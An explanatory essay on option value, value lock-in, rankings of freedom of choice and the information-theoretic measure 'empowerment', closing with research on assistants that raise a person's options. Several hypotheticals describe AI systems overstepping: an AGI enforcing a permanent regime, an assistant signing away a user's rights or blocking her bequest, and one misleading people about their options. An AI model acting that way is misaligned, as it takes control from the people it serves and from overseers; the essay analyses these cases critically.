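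Options can also be lost without a noticeable catastrophe, if one set of values becomes permanent. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, takes its definition of this "value lock-in" from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before the lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside it.

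This definition doesn't require that change be impossible. MacAskill rejects definitions that do, because they miss societies whose rulers could change course but never will. Such rulers may have as many options as before, but there is no longer any realistic chance that they will use them. In the example, this means q has dropped almost to zero.

MacAskill describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, could make this possible. A dominant power could write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it. It could give the AGI control of the police and the army, store copies of it in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors haven't drifted from their purpose. Rulers could also live beyond a natural lifespan. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who copied his mind and filled the Politburo, the police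 and the army with the copies. A regime might not need force if it could design citizens who approved of it.

None of this technology exists, and no past regime has managed anything like it. MacAskill replies that past rulers died, could not control what their successors believed, and faced rebellions and rivals, and that AGI could remove each of these obstacles. He is not confident that lock-in will happen, but his personal judgement is that the expected variance in how good the future turns out to be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. The case for taking lock-in seriously rests on the mechanisms, and it is weaker if AGI proves hard to control even for its builders.

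A group could also establish a permanent regime without planning one from the start. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), MacAskill suggests that a group might at first only make sure it stays in power, and start locking in particular laws or values later. The point of no return could then come well before the technology for permanent control exists.

MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that smaller permanent losses can matter more than some risks of extinction. They imagine a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero. It would also permanently establish more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If a future with neither extinction nor this government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without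 the government and 95 with it. Yet Bostrom's rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, favours the government. The example shows that following a rule which counts only catastrophes can mean giving up a great many options to prevent a small risk. The 5 per cent is an assumption, so the example doesn't show whether any real institution would do more harm than good.

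In another essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* (2026), MacAskill treats open options as one feature of "viatopia", an intermediate stage in which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that might be. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. Alongside a wide variety of possible futures, he lists people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. Without such reflection and debate, people would be unlikely to use their options well.

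### When the deciders are the problem

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises one popular use of Bostrom's reasoning. Someone unsure whether humanity's future will be good or bad on balance might still want to prevent extinction now, because survivors could choose extinction later, but extinction can't be reversed. According to the post, people in the worst futures are very unlikely to be able or willing to reflect carefully and agree on that choice. If they were, their world would probably not have become so bad.

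Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar point about settling space in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They think most of the expected badness of the future comes from worlds run by indifferent or malicious agents, including misaligned AI, who would make worse decisions than people could make today. They conclude that reducing extinction risk creates little option value, but they favour reducing it on other grounds.

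This objection is serious in the worked example because whether deciders heed the news matters only in the bad case. In the good case, those who ignore it take the step anyway, which is the right choice. If people heed the news nine times in ten in the good case but only one time in ten in the bad one, their average q is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, well above the threshold of 0.25. But only the bad-case q of 0.1 affects the value of waiting, which is therefore 10 + 40 × 0.1 = 14, less than the 20 from taking the step at once. Looking at how well people decide in general can therefore make waiting seem much better than it is.

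In a bad future, q might be low because the deciders have to understand that things are going badly, care about it, and be able to do something. If each has a probability of 0.6 given the ones before it, q is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, just under the threshold. One passage reprinted in the forum post is about the ability to act. If people settled distant star systems before reflecting together on what they wanted, the distances could make it very hard for them to coordinate afterwards, however good their intentions.

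The objection has limits, some of which are acknowledged in the post's own sources. According to another passage reprinted in the post, our descendants may learn things that change which outcomes we should fear, and option value can become "a highly relevant consideration" for people who give reasonably large credence to views on which a flourishing future would be very good. The objection is also much weaker for everyday options. If Ruth can no longer climb her stairs, she will notice and have every reason to use the cottage.

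When q is low, the calculation favours committing now, before worse people get to decide. But most rulers who have tried to bind their successors believed they were wiser than whoever came next, and MacAskill observes that past utopias often look dystopian to later generations. People who expect bad deciders in future would do better, where they can, to try to raise q than to lock in the outcome themselves. The forum post similarly argues for putting some effort into improving the future that survivors would inherit, not for increasing the risk of extinction.

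### The costs of never committing

Waiting can also go on too long. Suppose the news in the worked example could arrive in any year, and waiting for it is worth 60 minus 10 for each year it takes. Waiting then beats the 20 from stepping now only if the news will take less than four years on average. Someone who is always sure the news will come next year could keep waiting forever, losing another 10 each year.

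Deciders can also be too timid. Suppose they always avoid the step when the news is bad, but take it only with probability r when the news is good. Waiting a year is then worth 60r − 10, which exceeds 20 only if r is above 0.5. If they would never take the step whatever they learned, they lose 10 by keeping an option they would never use.

How much harm delay does also depends on whose losses count. Bostrom writes that even a delay of several million years in making good use of mature technology is brief compared with the time humanity might have ahead of it. But a much shorter delay matters to someone who is dying of a disease that faster research might have cured. Bostrom doesn't favour waiting indefinitely, since he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

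Waiting keeps an option open only if nobody else closes it in the meantime. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up its own development. But if the United States slowed down, China might press ahead, and a law that slowed improvements in software would be hard to enforce. He is still somewhat hopeful, because already powerful political leaders have little to gain from an upheaval, and each country would probably detect the other's cheating. However, some of his ways to delay involve giving one country or project a commanding lead. He admits that this raises the risk of autocracy, which could close many other options.

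People also tend to pay too much to keep options open. Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely tested this in "Keeping Doors Open" (2004) with a computer game in which players clicked on doors to enter rooms, then clicked inside the rooms to earn money. Moving between rooms had a cost. In one version the doors always stayed available, while in another, neglected doors shrank and eventually disappeared. Players in the second version spent more effort and money on keeping doors open, even when they had little interest in the rooms behind them.

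Telling players about the payoffs, giving them more practice and making the cost more obvious did not remove their tendency to keep doors open. In the last experiment, players could bring back a vanished door, so they had much less reason to keep it open, but many still did. Shin and Ariely took this as initial evidence that players were avoiding the loss of a door rather than seeking flexibility. The stakes were small, and clicking in a game is very different from making a career or constitutional decision. Still, the results are a good reason not to infer an option's value from how hard people try to keep it.

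Commitments that expire let people act without closing the question. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions, especially those on the rights of AI systems and the use of space, should lapse after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison, with a limit of 19 years. MacAskill cites the success of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

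An expiry date works only if people can still refuse to renew when it arrives. By then an institution may have gained the power to renew itself, which is the kind of gradual entrenchment that worries MacAskill. Some commitments are also valuable because they don't expire. Few people would build a house on land they might lose in five years, and an AI assistant or other helper that kept every option open would never let them build.

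## How to tell whether one set of options is larger than another

If an AI system takes an option from Ruth and gives her nothing in exchange, she has fewer options than before, because everything she can still do was already open to her. But most changes remove some options and add others. Suppose the system signs away her right to the cottage but gets her a free bus pass. Her old and new option sets each contain something the other lacks, so we need a rule for comparing them, and the obvious one is to count the options in each.

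Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three modest-looking axioms must rank sets by the number of options they contain. The no-choice axiom is that all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers any choice. The expansion axiom is that two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. The independence axiom is that adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, never changes how they compare. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) sets out the axioms and the proof.

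### Why the axioms lead to counting

Suppose Ruth might get to town by walking or by bus, taxi or train. Write A ~ B if two sets offer equal freedom and A > B if the first offers more. The no-choice axiom gives {walk} ~ {taxi} and {bus} ~ {train}. Adding the bus to the first comparison and the taxi to the second gives

{walk, bus} ~ {taxi, bus} and {taxi, bus} ~ {taxi, train}.

So {walk, bus} ~ {taxi, train}, although these sets have nothing in common. The same steps work for any two pairs.

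For three options against two, start from the expansion axiom, which gives {walk, bus} > {walk}. Adding the taxi to both sides gives

{walk, bus, taxi} > {walk, taxi}.

Since all pairs rank equally, any set of three options that includes a pair like this ranks above every pair. Adding an option to each of two equally ranked pairs, as before, shows that all sets of three rank equally. Repeating these steps gives the result for sets of any finite size.

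Pattanaik and Xu called their result the "naive principle of simply counting", and according to Barberà and colleagues, they found it too naive themselves. The theorem is therefore most useful as a guide to which axiom to give up. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms in turn. If we allow that adding a second option may leave freedom unchanged, the only new ranking this permits is one that treats all sets as equal. If we also stop assuming that removing a shared option preserves the comparison, we can count options up to a cap. With a cap of three, for example, a fourth option adds nothing. None of these rankings depends on how good the options are. Foster concluded that the no-choice axiom is the main source of the counting result.

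### Hard cases for each axiom

Amartya Sen objected to the no-choice axiom with an example about going home from the office. He thought it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when he may only hop home on one leg as when he may only walk. Together with independence, the axiom also implies that three bad options offer as much freedom as three good ones. In "Welfare, Preference and Freedom" (1991), Sen found it odd that someone choosing among options she sees as bad, awful and gruesome should have as much freedom as if she saw them as good, excellent and superb.

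A defender of counting can answer that the person with the better options is better off but no freer. Sen himself, in the lecture *Freedom of Choice* (1987), separated the extent of someone's freedom from its importance to their wellbeing. There is some evidence that people draw this distinction too. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira et al. surveyed people in several countries and found that a large majority ranked option sets by size when judging freedom but used a variety of rules when judging welfare. Counting may then be close to what many people mean by "more freedom". But we can't tell whether losing options harmed someone just from how many she lost.

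The expansion axiom is hard to defend for options nobody would choose. Sen's example is a second car much like the one already on offer, but with a defective gearbox. The buyer can't do any better than before, so she could reasonably deny that her opportunities have grown.

*Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (Garnett 2015) discusses a case from Pattanaik and Xu that challenges the independence axiom. Someone who can travel only by train and someone who can travel only in a red car both have no choice, so the no-choice axiom ranks their options equally. If each can also travel in a blue car, independence still ranks their options equally, even though the first person can now choose between a car and a train while the second can choose only the colour of the car.

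Counting options also lets trivial ones outweigh important ones. Garnett imagines a state that permits only heterosexual marriage but offers a large choice of fonts for the marriage licence. With a million fonts, it has a million options, while a state that lets people marry someone of either sex but uses a single font has two. The expansion axiom makes the second font count, and independence makes every later one count too. Foster's cap doesn't solve the problem, because a cap of two would make the states equal.

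### Counting only what a reasonable person might want

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 that an option adds to freedom only if it is significant, meaning that at least one reasonable person in the chooser's position would prefer it to everything else in the set. By this test, the car with the bad gearbox adds nothing, but each of the fonts may still count because some reasonable person may like it best.

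Jones and Sugden also proved that their rule conflicts with the no-choice axiom, which implies that two people with only one option each are equally free. Under their rule, someone who can only hop home gains freedom if she may also walk, because walking is significant, but someone who can only walk gains none if she may also hop. Both end up with the same two options, so the walker must have started with more freedom, which contradicts the axiom.

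Gustafsson's *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (2020) uses a similar proof to argue that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake. In its example, a rational person might prefer to buy insurance or to go without, but any rational person would prefer to get it free. Since free insurance is always best, adding the other two options to it doesn't improve anyone's freedom of choice. But freedom of choice is at least as good with all three options as with only buying and going without, and it is better with those two than with buying alone. So someone who can only take free insurance has better freedom of choice than someone who can only buy it, even though neither has a choice.

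Jones and Sugden explain their own paradox by saying that we value both having options that suit many reasonable preferences and making significant choices. Sugden points out that someone with three evenly matched options has to think hard, but adding a fourth that is obviously better may leave her with nothing to think about. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns when we ask about the overall value of both things. That reply isn't convincing, because if using one's judgement is part of the overall value, an obviously better option can reduce it, and we should reject his condition that adding options never makes freedom of choice worse. If Ruth's system finds her one outstandingly good option every day, she could get more of what she wants but have less and less to decide.

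In later work, summarised by Barberà and colleagues, Pattanaik and Xu compared sets by counting the options in each that at least one reasonable person would rank first in that set. A set containing only hopping still ties with a set containing only walking, at one each. A second version of the rule first removes any option that every reasonable person thinks is worse than something in the other set. Walking then beats hopping by 1 to 0, and three good options beat three bad ones by 3 to 0 if each good option is some reasonable person's first choice.

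Barberà and colleagues call this second ranking an ordering, but it can give inconsistent results. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, but some prefer an expensive taxi to walking, and others would rather hop than pay for the taxi. If each set contains only one option, walking ties with the taxi and the taxi ties with hopping, yet walking ranks above hopping.

Foster discusses a more cautious rule that leaves some sets unranked. One set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's, whichever of her possible preferences a person turns out to have. For Ruth, who might want fish or steak, a menu with both is as good as one that also has the salad, but the rule can't compare fish alone with steak alone. If we allow for every conceivable preference, the rule can compare two sets only when one contains the other.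 Foster also gives a way to fill in the missing comparisons, which in this extreme case amounts to counting the options. So counting makes most sense if we have no idea what people might want.

We usually have some idea of which preferences a person might have, but someone has to decide which ones are reasonable or possible. Jones and Sugden took the list of preferences as given, and a person's own preferences may not be on it. If Ruth wants to leave her house to a donkey sanctuary and the designers of her AI system think no reasonable person would, the system could block the bequest without counting it as a loss of freedom.

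### Weighing how different the options are

Another repair is to value a set for its variety. In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe value a set by the attributes found among its members. An attribute counts only once, however many members share it. Suppose being a car and being a train each have a weight of 5, and each car colour has a weight of 1. Together, a blue car and a red car score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while a blue car and a train score 5 + 1 + 5 = 11.

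Garnett gives a good reason to care about variety even if we don't judge what each option is worth. Someone who is sure that the blue car is the best way to travel may be mistaken, and a train protects her better against that mistake than a red car does. The argument resembles the one for option value, except that the uncertainty is about what is worth choosing.

The difficulty is measuring how much options differ. Two crosses on a ballot paper may be a centimetre apart and support opposite policies, while two paths through a park may be a hundred metres apart and lead to the same gate. Most people would say the votes differ more, but they would say so because they care who governs. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Van Hees (2004) looked for a ranking that accounts for diversity without relying on preferences. He found that how one measures distances between options is crucial,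 and that each of the proposals he examined led to an impossibility result.

The weights in Nehring and Puppe's approach raise the same problem. If each font on the marriage licence has a weight of one thousandth, a million fonts still add 1,000 to the score, so someone must decide to give each font an even lower weight.

### Measuring freedom without judging its worth

Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) tries to avoid such judgements. Carter distinguishes the specific value of a freedom, such as the value of being free to practise a religion, from its non-specific value, which it has simply as freedom. His measure is meant to track non-specific value. A government that may be wrong about how people should live has a reason to want such a measure, because it can then protect freedom without first deciding which freedoms are worth having.

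Carter builds on a formula by Hillel Steiner, which divides the number of actions a person is free to do by the total number of actions on a list. Someone free to do 6 out of 10 scores 0.6. Carter also takes account of which actions a person can do together, so the single parent who can either hold a job or stay home with her children does not count as free to do both. He distinguishes actions by physical features, such as where and when they take place, rather than by what they mean to anyone.

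The best-known objection to measures of this kind comes from Charles Taylor (1979), who compared London with communist Albania. Albania had abolished religion but had very few traffic lights, so London's restrictions probably stopped more individual acts each day. Taylor found it absurd to conclude that Albanians were freer. A defender of Carter's approach can reply that a state capable of abolishing religion also stops people from doing many other things, and the Albanian government did not let most citizens leave. This reply is good for a police state but much weaker for a system like Ruth's, which might take over a few important decisions and leave her free to go wherever she likes.

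Sugden's more basic objection is that we can't count options without first deciding which differences between them matter. A choice among 500 identical cans of Coke could count as 500 options or one. We could distinguish the cans by physical location without considering what anyone values, but that gives 500, which is the wrong answer for most purposes. Garnett defends counting against Sugden, but only as one component of a measure that can also give extra weight to especially valuable freedoms.

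### What a measure for an AI system has to settle

A designer has to specify what counts as one option before a computer can count options. Suppose Ruth can choose between two doctors, and her AI system has one colour scheme. An update then assigns her a doctor and offers her a thousand colour schemes. Her options have increased from 2 to 1,000 if each combination of doctor and colour scheme is an option, but fallen from 2 to 1 if only the doctors count.

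Money makes this harder, because even a small budget can be spent in infinitely many ways if people can divide goods finely enough. Pattanaik and Xu extended their approach to such cases, and one of the rankings it permits compares sets by volume. Doubling a budget then makes the set of affordable combinations 4 times as large if there are two goods, but 1,024 times as large if there are ten. The larger budget always gives the larger set, but how much larger depends on how many goods we distinguish. Barberà and colleagues add that when a result depends on several people's actions, each person can choose only an action, not the result. For example, Ruth can ask for an appointment with a particular doctor, but the surgery decides whether she gets it.

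Comparing sets of options also requires a way to tell options apart. Two doctors who would prescribe the same pills might count as one option on a medical measure, but a patient may care a great deal that one of them listens to her. Empowerment, which roughly counts the distinct outcomes an agent can reliably bring about, includes such differences only if the description of the world is detailed enough to record them. A more detailed description might also include trivial differences, such as colour schemes.

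Finally, the designer has to decide whether to weight options by their worth. Without weights, a system rewarded for the number of options Ruth has can take away her choice of doctor and still increase its reward by adding enough colour schemes. If options are weighted, someone has to choose the weights, a task that Sen called "inescapably evaluational". Ruth could set them herself, but she would have to think of every option in advance. A system that learned them from her past choices would give almost no weight to the cottage, because she has never wanted to live there.

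## Empowerment: measuring control over the future in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed measuring an agent's control by how much a later state of the world depends on what the agent does. Counting the available actions is a poor measure, because two actions may have the same result and the result of a single action may vary. They concluded that sugar gives a bacterium more possibilities, as high status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. To measure this, they treated actions as messages that an agent sends into the future, and used the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed in 1948 for communication channels.

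### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose Ruth is in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. You can't see the hall, but afterwards you learn which room she is in, and you want to know which door she took.

If she is equally likely to take any door, you would need two yes-or-no questions to find out, so your uncertainty is 2 bits. Once you know the room, you have no uncertainty left. The room therefore carries 2 bits of information about her choice. This is the mutual information between her action A and the later state S′:

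I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′)

H(A) is the uncertainty about her action before you learn the room, and H(A | S′) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H is the sum of each possibility's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign changed. For four equally likely doors, that gives −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the room. This form is usually easier to work with.

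Mutual information depends on how often Ruth takes each door. If she always takes the first, the room tells you nothing new, and the mutual information is zero even though the other three doors are open. Klyubin and colleagues therefore take the highest value over every possible mix of actions, which engineers call the channel capacity:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where p(a) is the probability of taking each action. Suppose one button takes Ruth to the kitchen, a second takes her to the garden, and a third takes her to one or the other at random. If she presses all three equally often, the mutual information is 1 − ⅓ = ⅔ of a bit. If she never presses the third, it is 1 bit, and this is her empowerment. The best mix of actions is only a device for measuring what her situation allows. Nobody assumes that she will behave that way.

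Here is what happens to Ruth's empowerment when we change the hall.

| What happens in the hall | Rooms she may end up in | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Each door leads to its own room | 4 | 2 bits |
| Two doors are locked, and if she tries one she settles for an open one | 2 | 1 bit |
| An assistant brings her to the best room whatever she does | 1 | 0 bits |
| Every door leads to a random room | 4 | 0 bits |

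The assistant leaves her with no empowerment even if she likes the room, because the formula doesn't measure how much she likes it. In the last row, she can still end up in any of the four rooms, but her choice of door doesn't affect which one. Her uncertainty about the room is 2 bits both before and after she chooses, so her choice carries no information about the room. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives the example of slippery ice, where an agent can slide to many places but can't control which one it reaches.

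Most real control is partial. Suppose a lift has buttons for up and down, but one time in ten it goes the opposite way. The uncertainty of a one-in-ten event is about 0.47 bits, so the capacity is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Being right 90 per cent of the time leaves only about half a bit because anyone looking at where the lift went can't tell which trips went wrong. If the lift stayed put when it failed, the failures would be obvious and the capacity would be 0.9 bits. The capacity is 0 bits if the lift goes the wrong way half the time, but a full bit if it always does, because the user could press the other button.

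### Effective empowerment

Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what a person could do rather than what they do. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses a related quantity called effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state under the policy the agent actually follows, averaged over the situations it meets. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely.

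Suppose Ruth can spend Thursday evening at choir or at the bridge club, and always gets to the one she chooses. She goes to choir nine times in ten. Her empowerment is 1 bit, but her effective empowerment is only

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

If she used to split her Thursdays equally, her score has dropped from 1 bit to 0.47 because she has come to prefer choir, even though she has lost no options. If she started tossing a coin to decide, her score would go back up to 1, but she would have no new options. If she knew exactly what she wanted and always did it, her score would be zero.

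Effective empowerment also does not measure the loss of options that a person never uses. If Ruth never plays bridge, her effective empowerment is zero both before and after the club closes, but her empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0. Likewise, signing away her right to the cottage leaves her effective empowerment unchanged, but lowers her empowerment if the description of the world includes where she lives.

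Researchers can estimate effective empowerment from records of behaviour, but empowerment also depends on what would happen if people did things they never do. Effective empowerment is the information that someone's actions carry, and it can't exceed their empowerment over the same period, so a high score shows that they have at least that much control. A low score could mean that they have few options or just settled habits.

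### Choosing a time horizon and a description of the world

Klyubin and colleagues let an agent take a fixed number of actions, then look at the state of the world after the last one. Suppose Ruth is in a long row of connecting rooms and can move left, move right or stay put. One step gives her 3 possible rooms, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Two steps give her nine sequences but only 5 possible rooms, or 2.32 bits, because going left and then right has the same result as staying put twice. If we also record her route, all nine sequences have different outcomes and she has 3.17 bits.

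Empowerment doesn't always increase with a longer horizon. If servants carry the man back to Locke's room before midnight, he has 1 bit when we measure ten minutes after he decides, because he can be in the room or in the hall, but 0 bits when we measure at midnight. A system that gives people plenty of choice from day to day but determines where they end up would look harmless if we measured only over a short horizon.

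The original definition also has the agent choose the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes a later version, due to Capdepuy, in which agents can react as they go. Suppose a lamp turns green or red at random, and the buttons for the kitchen and the garden swap whenever it is red. If Ruth has to choose a button before the lamp comes on, her choice doesn't change her odds of ending up in either place, so she has 0 bits of empowerment. If she can look at the lamp first, she can choose where she goes, so she has 1 bit.

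Someone also has to decide which results count as different. If trying a locked door left Ruth in the hall, and we counted staying there as a separate result, she would have three possible results and 1.58 bits instead of 1. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The results are the same if we look only at which page is open, but they differ if we include what the reader feels while turning it.

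They answer that an agent's control extends only to what it can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive any effect, this doesn't add to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could detect the firing. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the similar case of a robot that can push a box but can't sense the box's position. The restriction makes sense for a robot that has to work out its own empowerment, but less sense for people, who care about things they will never see. If Ruth pays for a well in a distant country, a measure based on her perceptions doesn't count the water it provides. Song and colleagues instead define the measure over the state of the world itself.

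### How to compute it

For small problems, researchers list the probability of each result given each action and run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts with a mix of actions and compares the results of each action with the average result across the mix. It then gives more weight to actions with more distinctive results, and repeats these steps until the mutual information stops rising.

Calculating empowerment this way soon becomes impractical because the number of action sequences grows rapidly with their length. With ten actions, there are a million sequences of six steps. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the method as requiring too much computation for a robot to use while operating, and proposes a faster approximation.

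In larger problems, researchers can train a neural network to pick out the state that actually came next from a set that also includes states from other occasions. If the network does better when it is given the agent's action, the action carries information about the future. Song and colleagues use this method to estimate the effective empowerment of AI agents that work with text. However, a network trained on what people usually do has little or no data on actions they rarely or never take.

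### Hard cases

**Trivial control.** The update that replaced Ruth's choice of two doctors with a choice of a thousand colour schemes raises her empowerment from 1 bit to about 10 if the description of the world includes colours, and lowers it to 0 if it doesn't. Taking the logarithm makes added trivial options count for less, but they still raise empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which a person's empowerment is higher when a robot blocks all her goals and gives her useless switches instead. She has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under the first robot policy, she can go to any one of the goals at any step, or never go, which makes 13 possible histories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. Under the second, she has only a board with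 seven switches. She can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Adding more switches would widen the gap without limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that an AI model drafted the preprint and did its derivations, but these two figures are easy to check by hand.

Leaving the switches out of the description of the world solves the problem here, but it means that someone has already decided what matters to her, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. It also wouldn't make empowerment a reliable proxy for what people can achieve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every result was a possible goal, so no result was trivial. They ranked situations by empowerment and by a score based on how reliably a person could reach each goal. The two rankings were still only moderately similar, with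 a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

**Dangerous options.** Suppose the hall gets a fifth door, which opens onto an empty lift shaft. Ruth's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 2.32, because falling down the shaft is one more distinct result. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) equates death with zero empowerment, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a natural reason to stay alive. Such an agent wouldn't step into the shaft, but anyone trying to raise Ruth's empowerment would still have a reason to leave the door unlocked.

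A man in an unlocked room who is sure that the door is locked has 1 bit of empowerment, since he would get out if he tried. His effective empowerment is zero because he never tries. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate, which may be wrong if it has a poor model of the world. This man estimates his empowerment at 0 bits, while the man in Locke's locked room has 0 bits and estimates 1. An AI system that misled people about their options could therefore leave their empowerment intact while making much of it useless to them.

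Scrambled controls have a similar effect. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the one she asks for nine times in ten and otherwise visibly fails. The outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about her goal. If someone secretly swaps the two commands, it still carries 0.9 bits, but her success rate drops from 90 per cent to zero. Once she learns of the swap, she can use the other command and succeed as often as before. The 0.9 bits correctly describe what an informed person could do, but not whether she is getting what she wants or the opposite.

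**Influence through other people.** People often need someone else's cooperation to get things done, and the formula treats that person's behaviour as part of the environment. When the success rate of Ruth's transfers to her nephew fell from 99 in 100 to 60 in 100, her empowerment over each transfer fell from about 0.96 bits to 0.41, assuming that no money moves unless she asks. If the system always agreed, she would have a full bit even though she still depended on its agreement, so the formula does not capture the republican objection to depending on a master, even a kind one.

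Measuring empowerment one person at a time can also miss control that people hold as a group. In an election with 101 voters, where the other 100 vote at random between two candidates, Ruth's vote matters only if the others split evenly, which happens about 8 times in 100, so her vote gives her about 0.005 bits of control over the result. Choosing between two brands of washing liquid gives her 1 bit, about two hundred times as much. If a government abolished the election, each voter would lose a negligible amount by this measure, although the voters as a group would lose all their control over who governs.

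Adding up individual scores doesn't solve this. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour each have a switch for the same light, and flipping either switch turns it on or off. Each has 1 bit of control if the other leaves their switch alone, but the light has only two states, so they can't have 2 bits between them. If the neighbour flips his switch at random after Ruth has flipped hers, she has no control over the light. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for one agent doesn't extend directly to several agents who affect each other.

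### Whether people seek empowerment

If people prefer situations in which they can bring about more, that is some reason to think empowerment captures something they care about. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players begin with earth, fire, water and air, and combine elements two at a time to discover up to 720 others. They get no external reward for doing so. The dataset covers 29,493 players and about 4.7 million attempted combinations.

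Brändle and colleagues scored each element by how many others it could lead to, rather than by calculating channel capacity. By this measure "human", which leads to 83 elements, is far more empowering than "alien", which leads to one. Their model of how promising each combination would look predicted players' choices better than how rarely the players had used the elements before (regression coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22). Players were also more likely to carry on after discovering an empowering element.

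Part of this effect comes from players choosing combinations that were likely to work. To control for this, Brändle and colleagues compared each chosen combination with a random alternative that had the same outcome, success or failure. Empowerment, calculated from the game's true structure, still predicted the choice, but with a coefficient of only 0.08. They also ran two smaller versions of the game with paid participants. The effect appeared among the 97 people who played with meaningful elements, but not among the 98 who saw scrambled pictures and nonsense names. People can apparently seek empowerment only when they have some idea of what their choices will lead to.

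The study is good evidence that players look beyond the next success. But the goal of the game is to make new elements, so one that leads to 83 others is useful to players whether or not they value having options for its own sake. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that other strategies, such as trying to make a particular element, might also explain some of the behaviour.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, used channel capacity itself. In their study, 26 children and 24 adults played Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools, for up to 20 minutes with no set objective. From each player's record, they estimated how much control the player had experienced in each situation and added up the estimates. Among both children and adults, players with higher totals had explored more of what the game offered.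 But a player who tries more things in more situations will tend to have a higher total, so the correlation doesn't show that anyone was seeking control. Lidayan and colleagues warn that the estimates depend heavily on how one describes the game's states.

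## AI assistants trained to increase a person's options

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants may still be able to help by giving her more control over what happens. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an example in which a robot operates four doors. The person is heading for door C, but a robot that wrongly guesses B opens only that door. A robot that tries to raise her empowerment would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because she can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

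The more usual approach is goal inference. The assistant keeps a list of goals the person might have and updates the probability of each as it observes her actions. This can fail if her real goal isn't on the list, if the list is very long, or if she behaves in ways the assistant's model doesn't allow for. Even if the assistant infers the right goal, it still has to choose how to help. If heavy boxes block a hallway, a robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end. She can get there either way, but she is free to stop halfway only if the robot clears a path.

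Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where a person stands in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks that only the robot can move. The averages leave out failed attempts.

| How the robot decides what to do | Person reaches the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two possible goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
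| Goal inference, every space a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on top of the person's real goal. She then waited beside the block, so the robot learned nothing new about her goal, and neither of them moved again. The empowerment method never got stuck this way, but it took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a short, correct list of possible goals. Empowerment is also a poor guide when the goal is obvious. If Ruth asks for her doctor's phone number, offering her a wider choice of doctors doesn't help her.

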